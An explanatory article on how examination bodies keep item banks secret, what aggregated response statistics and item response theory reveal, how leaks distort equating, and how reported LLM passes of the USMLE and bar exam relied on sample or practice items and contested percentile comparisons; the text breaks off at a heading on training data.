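# Confidential examination questions and AI benchmarking: what aggregated response data can and cannot show

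## What is an item bank, and what kinds of data does an examination produce?

An item bank is the store of questions, with their statistics, from which an examination body assembles its tests. An item is one question with its answer options and scoring key. An examination body is the organisation that owns the items and runs the examination. Bodies that license doctors, nurses and lawyers use item banks. They reuse many items, so they keep a live item (one still in use, or in reserve for a scored examination) secret, since a candidate who had read it beforehand would have an advantage. A released item is one whose text the body has made available to people outside it, usually after retiring the item.

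This secrecy makes it harder to find out how well a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, would do on a professional or admission examination. Outsiders cannot give a model the live examination and then publish the questions so that others can repeat the test, so they work with small sets of released items. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 language models with human test takers and ran into two limits. The banks behind high-stakes tests are usually confidential, and examination bodies generally do not publish individual test takers' answers. Outsiders get summaries of those answers instead, and how useful these are depends on how the examination body produced them.

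### The life of an item

A multiple-choice item has a stem that sets out the facts, a lead-in that asks the question, and a list of options. One option, the key, is correct. The others, called distractors, are wrong but should look plausible to someone who does not know the material.

State medical boards require new M.D. physicians to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Staff look for topics with too few items in the bank and ask committees of physicians and other experts to write more. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) reports that each committee member writes about 50 new items per year, and that the bank holds many thousands of items for each of the examination's Steps. A staff editor then removes flaws that would help a test-wise candidate or make an item hard for irrelevant reasons. At a three-day meeting,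 the author reads each item aloud and the committee accepts, rewrites or deletes it. The committee typically accepts 90 percent or more of the items. The figures are old, but the general process matches the current description from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2026), which develops the examination jointly with the Federation of State Medical Boards.

After review, the examination body pretests the new item by including it, unscored, in a real examination. The item is not labelled as a pretest, so candidates give it the same effort as the items that count. In 2009, the USMLE's practice was to collect answers from at least 200 examinees per item. The American bar examination also pretests items. According to The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* (2019), 25 of the 200 questions on its multiple-choice part were pretest items, and an item could take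 up to three years to go from first draft to administration.

After pretesting, a USMLE item generally went forward only if more than 30 and fewer than 97 percent of examinees answered it correctly and stronger examinees did better on it than weaker ones. A second committee then reviewed the item and its statistics and could approve it, order another pretest, return it to the writers or delete it. Many examination bodies also calibrate items at this stage, meaning they fit the parameters of a statistical model to the answers of many test takers.

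An approved item joins the live part of the bank and begins to count toward candidates' scores. Some examinations use fixed forms, which staff build to match other forms in difficulty. In others, a computer picks items one at a time. NCSBN's *NCLEX Core Values* explains that the American nursing examination re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and selects the next item from a large pool, so two candidates may see largely different questions. The bar examiners' database, described in The Bar Examiner's *MBE Test Development*, tracks each item from the first edits to its performance in the examination. USMLE committees re-reviewed live items every three years, about a third of the live bank each year. Items are eventually retired, as NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) outlines, and only then might their text become public.

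### A toy response matrix

All the statistics in this history come from one table, the response matrix, which has one row per test taker and one column per item and records every individual answer. The invented example below has five people, four items and options A to D.

| | Item 1 (key B) | Item 2 (key D) | Item 3 (key C) | Item 4 (key C) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B | D | C | A | 3 |
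| Ben | B | D | C | A | 3 |
| Chloe | B | D | A | D | 2 |
| Dev | B | A | A | C | 2 |
| Eva | C | B | D | C | 1 |
| **Facility** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

Facility is the proportion of test takers who answer an item correctly. Four of the five chose B on item 1, so its facility is 0.8. A high facility means an easy item, even though the USMLE literature calls this same proportion "item difficulty".

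The response distribution of an item gives the share of test takers who chose each option. For item 3, 40 percent chose A, none chose B, 40 percent chose C and 20 percent chose D. The item's facility is one of these shares, the 40 percent who chose the key, C. The other shares describe the distractors. A attracted as many test takers as the key, and B attracted none.

Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger from weaker test takers. A common measure is the item-total correlation. Write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and correlate that column with the total scores. For item 3 the column is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the totals are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1. The mean of the column is 0.4 and the mean total is 2.2. Multiplying each person's two deviations from these means and adding up the products gives 1.6. The squared deviations add up to 1.2 for the item and 2.8 for the totals, so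 the correlation is 1.6 / √(1.2 × 2.8), or about 0.87. (Item 3 is itself a quarter of the total, which inflates the figure; against the other three items alone the correlation is 0.41.)

Item 4 has the same facility and response distribution as item 3, but its item-total correlation is about −0.76. Dev and Eva answered it correctly, while Ana and Ben, the strongest of the five, both chose A. A review committee would suspect that the key is wrong. It could not suspect this from the response distribution alone, which does not record who chose each option. The answers in each column can be rearranged among the five people to give 90,000 different tables with these same four distributions, so the matrix cannot be reconstructed from the distributions.

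### Two theories of the same answers

Facility and the item-total correlation belong to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Its statistics are easy to compute and need few assumptions, but they depend on who sat the test. The same item might have a facility of 0.9 among final-year medical students and 0.3 among first-years.

Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the person from the item. It is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's parameters. For multiple-choice items a common member is the three-parameter logistic model:

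P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given person answers a given item correctly. θ (theta) is that person's ability, measured on a scale defined by the model. The difficulty b is a position on the same scale, and P is halfway between c and 1 when θ equals b. Unlike facility, b is higher for harder items. The discrimination a determines how steeply P rises as θ passes b. The larger a is, the more the chance of a correct answer differs between people just below b and people just above it.

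The guessing parameter c is the probability that someone whose ability is far too low for an item will still answer it correctly. Blind guessing among four options would give a c of 0.25, but calibrated values often differ. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the agency responsible for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), has published values from 0.14 to 0.43 for one set of grade 4 reading items. The factor (1 − c) compresses the curve into the range from c to 1. De Ayala points out in *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (2022) that this also makes the curve less steep.

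The version of the formula in NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (2008) has an extra constant, 1.7, in front of a. Anyone using a value of a from NAEP's tables in the formula above therefore has to multiply it by 1.7 first.

Nobody observes θ, a, b or c directly, so calibration estimates the item parameters from the response matrix. For NAEP, NCES writes a likelihood that relates each student's answers to the student's ability and the parameters of the items the student was given. It then uses marginal maximum likelihood, which roughly means finding the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, averaged over the spread of ability in the population. Five people would be far too few for this. With a large enough sample, if the model fits, the parameters stay comparable even where no two people answered the same set of items. This matters in practice because the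 response matrix of a large examination has many empty cells.

### Levels of disclosure

An examination body can let out more or less of all this. The levels run from nothing at all to the whole matrix.

| What the body discloses | What an outsider would see of the toy examination |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| Total scores | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Response distributions | For item 3: A 40%, B 0%, C 40%, D 20%; likewise for the other items |
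| Item parameters | a, b and c for each item, given enough people to fit them |
| Full response matrix | All twenty answers, each in its row |

Only the last level contains everything above it. Response distributions give the average total score (the four facilities add up to 2.2) but not how the scores spread around it. Item parameters don't describe the distractors, because the three-parameter model distinguishes only right answers from wrong ones. The middle levels are the aggregated data that outsiders mostly work with. The body computes these statistics from the response matrix and publishes them without the matrix itself.

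Examinations differ in how much response data they release, and some release different amounts for different items. Cambridge University Press & Assessment has released a set of 772 English reading items for learners. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) worked with the 448 items that came with response distributions, each from at least 100 candidates. They also list a discrimination value for every option among the dataset's contents, but Säuberli and colleagues, who used the same dataset two years later, write that no discrimination values were available to them. NAEP publishes response distributions and item parameters for a subset of its past items. PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, releases the most detailed data of the three, with the full set of individual students' responses available to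 download from the *PISA 2022 Database*.

Inep, the institute that runs ENEM, the examination Brazilians take at the end of secondary school, has published candidates' individual answers while withholding item parameters. CMRI (2022), the Brazilian commission that hears appeals over access to public information, records a citizen's request for the a, b and c parameters of every item since 2009. Inep replied that it could disclose parameters only five years after an examination. But it had already published individual answers from several of those years, and a thesis by Rubini used them to compute the share of candidates who chose each key and distractor in the science tests from 2009 to 2017, and then to fit the three-parameter model to each year's test. When the response matrix is public, withholding the parameters therefore withholds only the official estimates. Publishing the matrix also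 raises concerns about candidates' privacy. In CMRI's *Decisão nº 113/2022* (2022), Inep explains that it would make the individual data, including item parameters, available for public download again once it had altered the files so that nobody could identify participants.

A testing body can publish or withhold item text whatever level of response data it releases. PISA publishes its students' answers but not most of its questions. ACER's *Reports and data* notes that the OECD releases some items after each cycle and replaces them with new ones. An outsider may therefore know how thousands of students answered an item without having seen the question. Even when item text and statistics are both public, they may be of little use together if an outsider can't tell which statistics belong to which item. Klugman, who has written code for building and scoring tests from public items, counts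 a list that matches each item to its parameter estimates among the essential ingredients.

### What others need to repeat a benchmark result

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Repeating someone else's result requires open item text and answer keys, among other things. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for releasing the content of each item, the test conditions, the model's responses, and the item-by-item scores. The accompanying OpenEval archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It is in effect a response matrix with models in place of people, and like matrices from human examinations, it has many missing entries.

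*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and the settings, and to keep full logs. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The company matters because two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Outputs also vary from run to run, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. A repeated test will therefore seldom give the same result on every item, so it is more sensible to compare scores with their margins of error. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices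 for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

Publishing items also risks what researchers call contamination, in which the items end up in a model's training data. According to the Network's guidance, keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. Some benchmark developers have therefore begun to keep their items confidential, as examination bodies do. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation for language models, withholds every live item along with its scoring material. It plans to release a simplified version of its test software, with about ten to twenty grammar items per language that were never live. Readers will then be able to see what the test is like and run something similar, but not re-run the scored items. Säuberli and colleagues instead used only public data so that their results would be reproducible. This left them with 549 NAEP items and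 504 Cambridge items, with no individual answers for any of them.

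## Why do examination bodies keep their questions secret?

Examination bodies keep their questions secret to prevent candidates from gaining an unfair advantage and to be able to use the questions again. Reuse saves the cost of writing and pretesting replacements. It also allows a body to put scores from different examination dates on the same scale.

### How reused items link scores

Examination staff cannot make two test forms exactly equal in difficulty, so they use a statistical adjustment called equating to keep candidates from failing because they sat the harder form. Average scores alone are not enough for equating, because an average can fall either because the form was harder or because the candidates were weaker. Albanese (2015), then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), reports that about 60 percent of candidates who sit the multiple-choice part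 of the American bar examination in February are retaking it, against fewer than 20 percent in July. The proportion of candidates who answer the same item correctly is often 5 to 10 percent higher in July than in February.

To tell the two explanations apart, the body repeats some items from earlier forms. These linking items have not changed, so if candidates do worse on them than earlier candidates did, the new group must be weaker. *Item Banks and On-Demand Tests* (2012), from the English examination board AQA, gives a rule of thumb that two forms should share at least 20 percent of their items. NCBE chooses a set of linking items that resembles the whole examination in miniature, keeps their wording the same, and prints each one close to its previous position. Each new form links to at least two earlier ones, and the chain of links goes back to July 1972, although no item from that year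 is still in use.

An invented examination has 100 items, 20 of which also appeared on the previous form. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| | Previous form | New form, no leak | New form, linking items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 linking items | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 80 other items | 56 | 52 | 52 |
| Points added to each score | | 4 | 8 |

Without a leak, the new candidates score the same on the linking items as the previous candidates did, so the two groups are equally able. The new group scores 52 on the other items, compared with 56 for the previous group, so the new group's items must be harder. The simplest form of equating adds 4 points to each new candidate's score to compensate.

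Now suppose that a quarter of the new candidates have seen the linking items and answer 18 of them correctly instead of 14. The average rises to 15, so the new group looks 5 percentage points more able than the previous one, or 4 correct answers on 80 items. Staff would conclude that the previous group would have scored only 48 on the new items, and they would add 8 points instead of 4. Honest candidates would get 4 points too many, and those who saw the items would get 8 too many because they also gained 4 on the linking items. If the pass mark stays the same, some candidates of both kinds will pass when they should have failed.

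A leak elsewhere in the form has the opposite effect on honest candidates. If the same quarter of candidates had seen 20 of the other 80 items and gained 4 points on those, the average on the 80 would be 53. The form would look only 3 points harder, and honest candidates would receive one point less than they should.

NCBE's actual procedure adjusts IRT parameters rather than averages, and it drops any linking item whose parameters have changed since its last use. This should catch leaked items if there are only a few. If most of the linking items leaked, they would become easier together, which would be hard to distinguish from a better-prepared group.

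Akın-Arıkan and Cohen (2023), in *The Impact of Item Preknowledge on Scaling and Equating*, simulated leaks of this kind with 2,000 people and a 40-item test that included ten linking items. Depending on the condition, 5 to 60 percent of the people knew two, six or all ten linking items in advance and had a 90 percent chance of answering those items correctly. Equated scores were nearly unbiased without a leak and too high in every condition with one. In the worst case they were too high by an average of 8.46 raw points, about a fifth of the test. When only two items leaked and at most 10 percent of people knew them, the bias was almost the same as without a leak. Small leaks are therefore tolerable, at least for the scale as a whole, though the people who benefit still get scores they have not earned.

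### How much easier does a known item become?

Until autumn 2017, students at Charité, the Berlin medical school, handed in their question papers after each examination. The school then began letting students take the papers home and put the answer keys online, but it went on reusing items from its bank of more than 20,000, which made the change close to an experiment. In *Feedback, fairness, and validity* (2022), researchers at the school compared 10,148 item uses from the next five terms. The average facility was 0.66 for new items, 0.71 for reused items that had stayed secret and 0.83 for reused items that students had been free to take home.

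Part of that gap may come from differences between the items, so the researchers also compared each reused item with its own first use. Facility had risen by 0.11 for the disclosed items, meaning that about eleven more students in every hundred answered them correctly, and had hardly changed (−0.01) for the secret ones. The disclosed items separated stronger from weaker students slightly better than before, perhaps because stronger students memorise more. The researchers suspect that the effect would be larger with a smaller bank, where there is less to memorise.

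Other studies found much smaller effects, or none. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, on a British examination for physicians, reports no significant change in difficulty when confidential items were used a second or third time. In *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015), 988 people took the American family medicine examination twice in one year, with 99 items common to both forms. On the second attempt they did better on the common items than on the others by 0.029 logits, the unit of the ability scale. For an item that someone has an even chance of answering correctly, this raises the chance by less than one percentage point. They answered about 15 percent of the repeated items wrong the first time and right the second, but also about 11 percent right the first time and wrong the second.

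I'd expect these results to differ, because the circumstances differed.

A candidate who has seen a question once, under time pressure and without learning the answer, remembers little that helps. At Charité, later students could get the exact text and the answer key. When questions leak slowly, the help later candidates get can fall between these two cases. *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment*, which followed reused questions at a medical school over five years, concludes that reuse is feasible if the school limits how often it repeats each question.

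South Korea's medical licensing examination began disclosing its items in 2012. *Effects of test item disclosure on medical licensing examination* reports that candidates answered 75 percent of items correctly on average in the three years before the change and 76 percent in the three years after. The examination is sometimes cited as evidence that disclosure does no harm, but the Charité researchers point out that it did not reuse the disclosed items. The comparison suggests that reading old papers did not make new ones noticeably easier, but it does not show what would happen if the examination reused old items.

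### Two leaks and their consequences

In early 2023, after anonymous tips, the NBME's analysts examined USMLE results from test centres in Jordan, Nepal and Pakistan. MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* describes their findings, as set out in court documents. Candidates at the one centre in Nepal averaged 240 on the 2022 Step 1 examination, while no other centre among more than 400 worldwide averaged above 227. Candidates in Nepal were also among the fastest to answer, and unusually many gave the same wrong answers. Bookings there rose in the months before new items entered the pool, as one would expect if candidates had seen the old ones. Investigators also found online groups that appeared to be collecting and sharing live items.

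The programme identified 832 people whose passing scores it had reason to doubt. According to NRMP (2024), the body that matches graduates to residency posts, the programme announced on January 31, 2024 that it had invalidated the scores of a group of examinees associated with Nepal. They would have to take another examination to validate their results. One of them, Latika Giri, sued, alleging discrimination against Nepali doctors. She maintains that she studied hard and did not cheat, and MDedge reports that she had taken the three Steps in Nepal, India and Connecticut. In February 2024 a federal judge declined to restore the scores while the case continued, citing the danger to patients if unqualified people became doctors. The order did not settle whether Giri had cheated. Much of the evidence depended on matching one person's answers with another's, which cannot be done from response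 distributions.

India's 2026 entrance examination for medical schools, NEET-UG, leaked before anyone had sat it. Singh (2026), in *NEET-UG 2026*, reports that three teachers had helped finalise the questions and translate them into Marathi. They worked in a secure setting but went home each evening. Investigators believe that they memorised the paper and taught its questions in their coaching classes without saying where they came from. Someone then typed up the questions and sold them, and a candidate who received a copy reported it. The authorities cancelled the examination on May 12, and police arrested 13 people. Sen (2026), in *NEET-UG 2026 re-exam*, reports that candidates had sat the cancelled paper on May 3 and had to sit another on June 21. Nobody had stolen a physical paper, and an examination body that never reused questions would have been just as vulnerable to this kind of leak.

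### What it costs to replace an item

Few published figures show what it costs to develop an exam question. *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), a National Academies review of spending on the American school assessment, gives the most detailed ones. Writing and reviewing one question with fixed answer options costs $1,000 to $2,500. Trying it out on pupils costs another $25,000 to $35,000, and about half of new questions fail at that stage. If we take the middle of each range and count two attempts for every success, a usable question costs about $63,500. The actual cost of adding one more question is lower, because the trial figures probably include a share of fixed costs and staff can revise a rejected question and try it again.

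NAEP is also unusually expensive. The panel estimated that an item typically costs between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000 elsewhere, including the trial. At the higher figure, 200 new items would cost about $600,000, plus the cost of any items that were rejected. A large licensing programme could perhaps afford that for each sitting, but a small one with a few hundred candidates could not. Programmes that test all year round would need new items continuously.

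Computers can produce items more cheaply. *Using Content Coding and Automatic Item Generation to Improve Test Security* (2022) describes how one template, on telling a cold from influenza, generated 528 items by varying symptoms such as cough and temperature. A bank of such items is harder to memorise word for word, but it is less varied than its size suggests, because someone who has learned the rule behind the template can answer all 528.

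### The law on secrecy and access

Examination bodies protect their questions mainly through copyright and agreements with candidates. Hill (2018), who had just taken charge of test security at NCBE, wrote that some questions from each bar examination would be reused in later ones, so their security still mattered after the examination. In its copyright notice, NCBE forbids candidates to disclose any question, even orally, and warns of civil and criminal penalties, cancelled scores and refusal of admission to the bar. It also pays a web-crawling service to look for questions that candidates have recreated from memory, and asks websites to remove them. The Free Press Journal's *NEET PG 2026* (2026) reports that the board that runs India's entrance examination for postgraduate medical training warned candidates and coaching institutes that circulating remembered questions breached the candidates'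 non-disclosure agreement.

NAEP is different because Congress wrote public access into the law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, parents and other members of the public may see all of its questions, including complete current tests. They must ask in writing, and officials must give them access in a secure setting within 45 days. Nobody may copy the items or take them away, which seems to rule out entering them into a language model. If someone complains about an item in writing, NAEP's Assessment Board must review the complaint in consultation with the Commissioner for Education Statistics and revise the item if necessary. The Secretary of Education reports all complaints to Congress.

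The same law lets the Commissioner withhold questions intended for reuse, even from freedom of information requests, for up to ten years after their first use. The period can be longer if necessary to protect long-term trend data. An unauthorised person who knowingly discloses the questions risks a fine or a felony charge. NAEP may not be used to rank or reward individual pupils, so they have little reason to cheat. The secrecy mostly protects comparisons between years, which would fail if teachers began to teach the reused questions.

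### What language models add to the risk

Anyone who pastes an examination question into a commercial chatbot sends it to the company that runs the model. Depending on the terms of service, the company may store the question or use it to train later models. The examination body has no easy way to check whether the company has deleted it. A later model might also reproduce the question, or something close to it, for a candidate who asks for practice questions. Testing a model on live questions can therefore expose them even if the tester does not publish them.

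Candidates may also be able to get similar items without any leak. Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write items for the American family medicine examination from public descriptions of a doctor's work. Only GPT-4o, through a secure cloud environment, was also given the board's confidential writing guidelines, detailed blueprint and sample items. They then measured how similar the 120 items written from public information were to the 40 written with the confidential material.

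The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the two sets of items. A program turns the text of each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two lists that point in the same direction score 1. The average similarity between the sets was 0.56 with one such program and 0.70 with another. The researchers count 0.65 and above as high. Narrow topics leave fewer ways to write a sensible question. Claude's items on high blood pressure reached 0.77 and 0.87, while no model scored above 0.47 on immunisation.

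This evidence of a threat is weaker than it may look. The researchers compared one set of machine-written items with another, and did not measure how similar either set was to the live bank. Two items on high blood pressure can also score as similar even when knowing the answer to one doesn't help with the other. The researchers note that working through thousands of good practice items may amount to ordinary, intensive study. However, newer models have since replaced all three they tested, and candidates can generate as many items as they like.

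Examination bodies can use the same models to write their own items. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) cites two small studies, with 36 and 207 participants, in which machine-written and human-written items had similar distributions of difficulty. If good items become cheap to write, the cost of replacing them will be a weaker reason for secrecy. Pretesting would still cost money, and linking would still need items that candidates have not seen.

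### The case for publishing

Candidates, parents and journalists have long argued that people should be able to inspect a test that decides their future. In 2001 Education Week reported that the Arizona Republic newspaper had sued the state's education department to see a graduation test that about 90 percent of pupils had failed when it was first given. The paper wanted the public to judge whether the questions were fair. A father in Ohio had won a similar case in 1997. Such complaints continue. In July 2026, *‘No notice, no response sheets’* (Grover, 2026) reported that foreign-trained doctors in India were demanding answers about their licensing examination after sudden changes of format and a record low pass rate.

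Outsiders who can read the questions may find a wrong answer key, an ambiguous option or a question that disadvantages one group. An internal committee can miss these problems, and statistical analysis does not always detect them. Candidates also benefit from seeing the questions, because they can learn little from a score about what they got wrong. Giving students feedback became much easier once Charité let them take their papers home. Secrecy also makes errors harder to contest, and the people most likely to notice one are often those who have just sat the examination.

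Some programmes publish every paper, as six American states did in 2001. In Massachusetts, one of the six, the official in charge put the extra cost at 10 to 15 percent of a $5 million annual budget. The state tried out new items alongside the scored ones at each sitting, so it always had replacements ready. Arizona's schools superintendent estimated that publishing everything would multiply the state's testing costs by eight, but the Massachusetts figure deserves more weight because it came from a programme that was already publishing. Publication had a drawback in Texas, where some teachers taught pupils to choose the answer with a division in it whenever a question contained the words "if" and "times".

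British school examinations have traditionally worked in a similar way. As AQA explains, examiners write a whole new paper, use it once and release it for practice. They set grade boundaries after the examination, by human judgement, statistical forecasts or both. This avoids the need for secret linking items, but comparisons between years depend on how good those judgements and forecasts are.

If linking uses about a fifth of the items, an examination body could in principle keep that fifth secret and release the rest after each sitting. Linking alone therefore does not justify keeping a whole examination secret, and the case for withholding the other items depends mainly on the cost of replacing them. That cost is hardest to bear for examinations that candidates can take at almost any time. AQA argues that such programmes could not retire items fast enough to publish past tests regularly,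 and would have to offer a limited number of practice tests instead.

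## What are AI systems tested on when the live examination is closed?

In January 2023 the news site MedPage Today reported that AI had passed the US medical licensing examination, and Medscape added that ChatGPT had done so without cramming. Two months later OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination with a score around the top 10 percent. No model had taken either live examination, because the items were secret. The researchers instead used substitutes, such as an examination body's free sample items or the practice questions it sells. The meaning of a score on a substitute depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real examination and on whether the model had already been trained on the items.

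### ChatGPT and the medical licensing examination

*Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) revisits the four studies behind the medical claims. All five researchers worked for the NBME, which co-owns the examination. This gave them access to statistics that outsiders lack, but their employer also has a stake in how the public sees its test. They point out that none of the AI systems had been tested on an actual USMLE examination, because that material is not available to external researchers.

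Two of the four studies used MedQA, a public collection of medical questions. A Google model, Flan-PaLM, answered 67.6 percent of them correctly. Flan-PaLM's developers described MedQA as consisting of USMLE questions, but most of the items came from commercial exam-preparation websites, though some are official sample items. Nobody knows whether the rest are as hard as live items, so a score on them cannot be compared with the pass mark. The examination programme had made a similar complaint in a public statement, saying there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass but that a dramatic improvement would not be surprising (USMLE, 2023).

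The other two studies used the sample items that the USMLE posts for candidates, which are real items from past examinations. Their results differed widely. On Step 1, the first of the examination's three parts, one team reported that ChatGPT answered 64.4 percent correctly. The other reported 55.1 percent when it left out the roughly one-third of items on which ChatGPT did not settle on an answer, and 36.1 percent when it counted them as wrong, as the real examination does with missing answers. Under that rule, ChatGPT scored below the approximate pass mark of 60 percent on all three Steps, although the second team had written that it was "comfortably within the passing range".

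Yaneva and colleagues repeated the test with stricter rules. Between February 20 and March 19, 2023, they gave ChatGPT 3.5 all 377 sample items, word for word and without extra instructions. They presented each item three times, each time in a new session. Two raters scored every response and accepted it only if ChatGPT named the answer in the key as the single correct one.

| | Sample items | Correct in three runs | Items on a live form |
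|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 120 | 61%, 64%, 64% | about 280 |
| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge | 120 | 71%, 68%, 72% | about 318 |
| Step 3 | 137 | 59%, 58%, 64% | about 503 |

(The paper's abstract mentions only one Step 3 run below 60 percent, but its table of results shows two.)

ChatGPT's performance varied more than the totals show. On 76 of the 377 items, it was right in some runs and wrong in others. It did worst on the 25 items about statistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, answering 32 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent on everything else. The set also included 52 items with an image or another element that this version of ChatGPT could not read. Earlier teams had left such items out. Yaneva and colleagues submitted only the text, and ChatGPT still answered about half of them correctly, sometimes after describing a graph it had not been given. Some of these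 items may be answerable without their images. Excluding such items also changes what the test covers, because subjects such as radiology, dermatology and cardiology rely more heavily on images.

Yaneva and colleagues think ChatGPT's scores on the sample questions are consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2, but go no further. The real pass mark is not a fixed 60 percent, because each live form has its own equating adjustment, and the sample sets never went through that process. Staff built the sample sets to a shortened version of the content plan, with looser control over difficulty. The Step 1 and Step 2 samples were about as hard as live forms, but the Step 3 sample was noticeably easier. The researchers expect that at least two of the three runs would have fallen below 60 percent on a live Step 3 form. Step 3 also includes a computer simulation of patient care, on which nobody had tested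 ChatGPT.

Outsiders had the same 377 items but could not have made that correction for difficulty, because the NBME does not publish how difficult its live forms are. An outside team could reasonably have treated all three sample sets alike and reported a borderline pass on Step 3.

Passing is also a lower standard than the headlines implied. On average, first-time candidates from accredited medical schools in the United States and Canada score about two standard deviations above the pass mark. If their scores follow a bell curve, someone exactly at the pass mark outscores only about 2 percent of them.

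### GPT-4 and the bar examination

The 2023 bar exam claim concerns GPT-4, which is now long out of date, but the later dispute about it shows how much can depend on details that a headline leaves out. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues ran the test, described in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), and OpenAI reported the result when it launched the model. The Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states now use, is worth 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates draft a legal document from supplied materials.

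GPT-4 was tested on the written questions from the July 2022 bar exam, which many state bars post after the examination, but not on that sitting's multiple-choice questions. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* incorrectly reports that it "took all sections of the July 2022 bar exam". For the multiple-choice half, the researchers bought a practice examination that the NCBE had assembled from questions in earlier sittings. It resembles a full-length test, but no group of candidates ever sat it in that form. The researchers could not republish the questions, although anyone else can buy them. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), an earlier test of GPT-3.5 by two of the same researchers, used a different set of NCBE practice material, which cost about $300. Others can repeat tests that use commercial material as long as the seller keeps offering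 the same edition.

GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while users of the NCBE's practice platform averaged 68 percent. The researchers converted GPT-4's result to 157 points and gave its written answers 140, for a total of 297. OpenAI reported a total of 298. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

The evidence from the written half is weaker. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers themselves by comparing them with good answers by real candidates, which state bars publish without their scores. The researchers also gave the model one sub-question at a time, after finding that this produced more detailed answers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) objects that official graders work from a detailed rubric, train for the task, and first grade 30 trial essays blind to make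 sure they agree. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not copy this process, and have published all the model's answers so readers can judge them.

Even so, the claim that GPT-4 passed does not depend on precise essay grades. With the same multiple-choice score, GPT-4 could have lost 24 of its 140 written points and still reached 273, the highest pass mark in any state.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

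The claim about the top 10 percent also requires a distribution of human scores, which the NCBE does not publish. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites score distributions for other examinations but none for the bar. Martínez found the claim's most likely origin in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentions a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" that would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar examination until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

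According to NCBE figures, most people who take the bar examination in February have failed it before, so the February chart compares GPT-4 with an unusually weak group. Martínez looked up the same score on a July chart, then estimated where it would rank among first-time candidates and among those who passed.

| Comparison group | Total score | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
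| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because no public table covers those groups. Martínez assumed that first-timers' total scores follow a bell curve. The NCBE gives their average on the multiple-choice half as 143.8. It scales the written half to match, so the average total should be about 287.6. Martínez worked out the spread from the share of first-timers who pass in New York. If x is the pass mark, μ the average, and z the number of standard deviations between them on a bell curve with that pass rate, the standard deviation is

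σ = (x − μ) / z

The percentiles that Martínez published imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. About 31 percent of first-time test-takers scored below 270, the most common pass mark, and the other 69 percent passed. Of those 69, 31 scored below 298, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile among those who passed. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but that corresponds to a score of 300 in the paper's conversion table.

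These calculations use only aggregated data, and they assume that scores follow a bell curve with a spread taken from one state. A list of total scores would have settled the matter without either assumption. The gap between February and July doesn't depend on these assumptions, because both figures come from official charts. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Each row of the table can be a correct answer to a different question. But a reader who hears "top 10 percent of test takers" is unlikely to think of a group in which most people have failed before, and OpenAI did not say that it had used such a group.

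Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half 50 times and got 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the prompt affected the score more than repeating the test did. GPT-4 scored 70.9 percent when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when given worked examples and a tailored instruction. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. A model's reported percentile therefore depends partly on how it was prompted.

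### How public items get into training data

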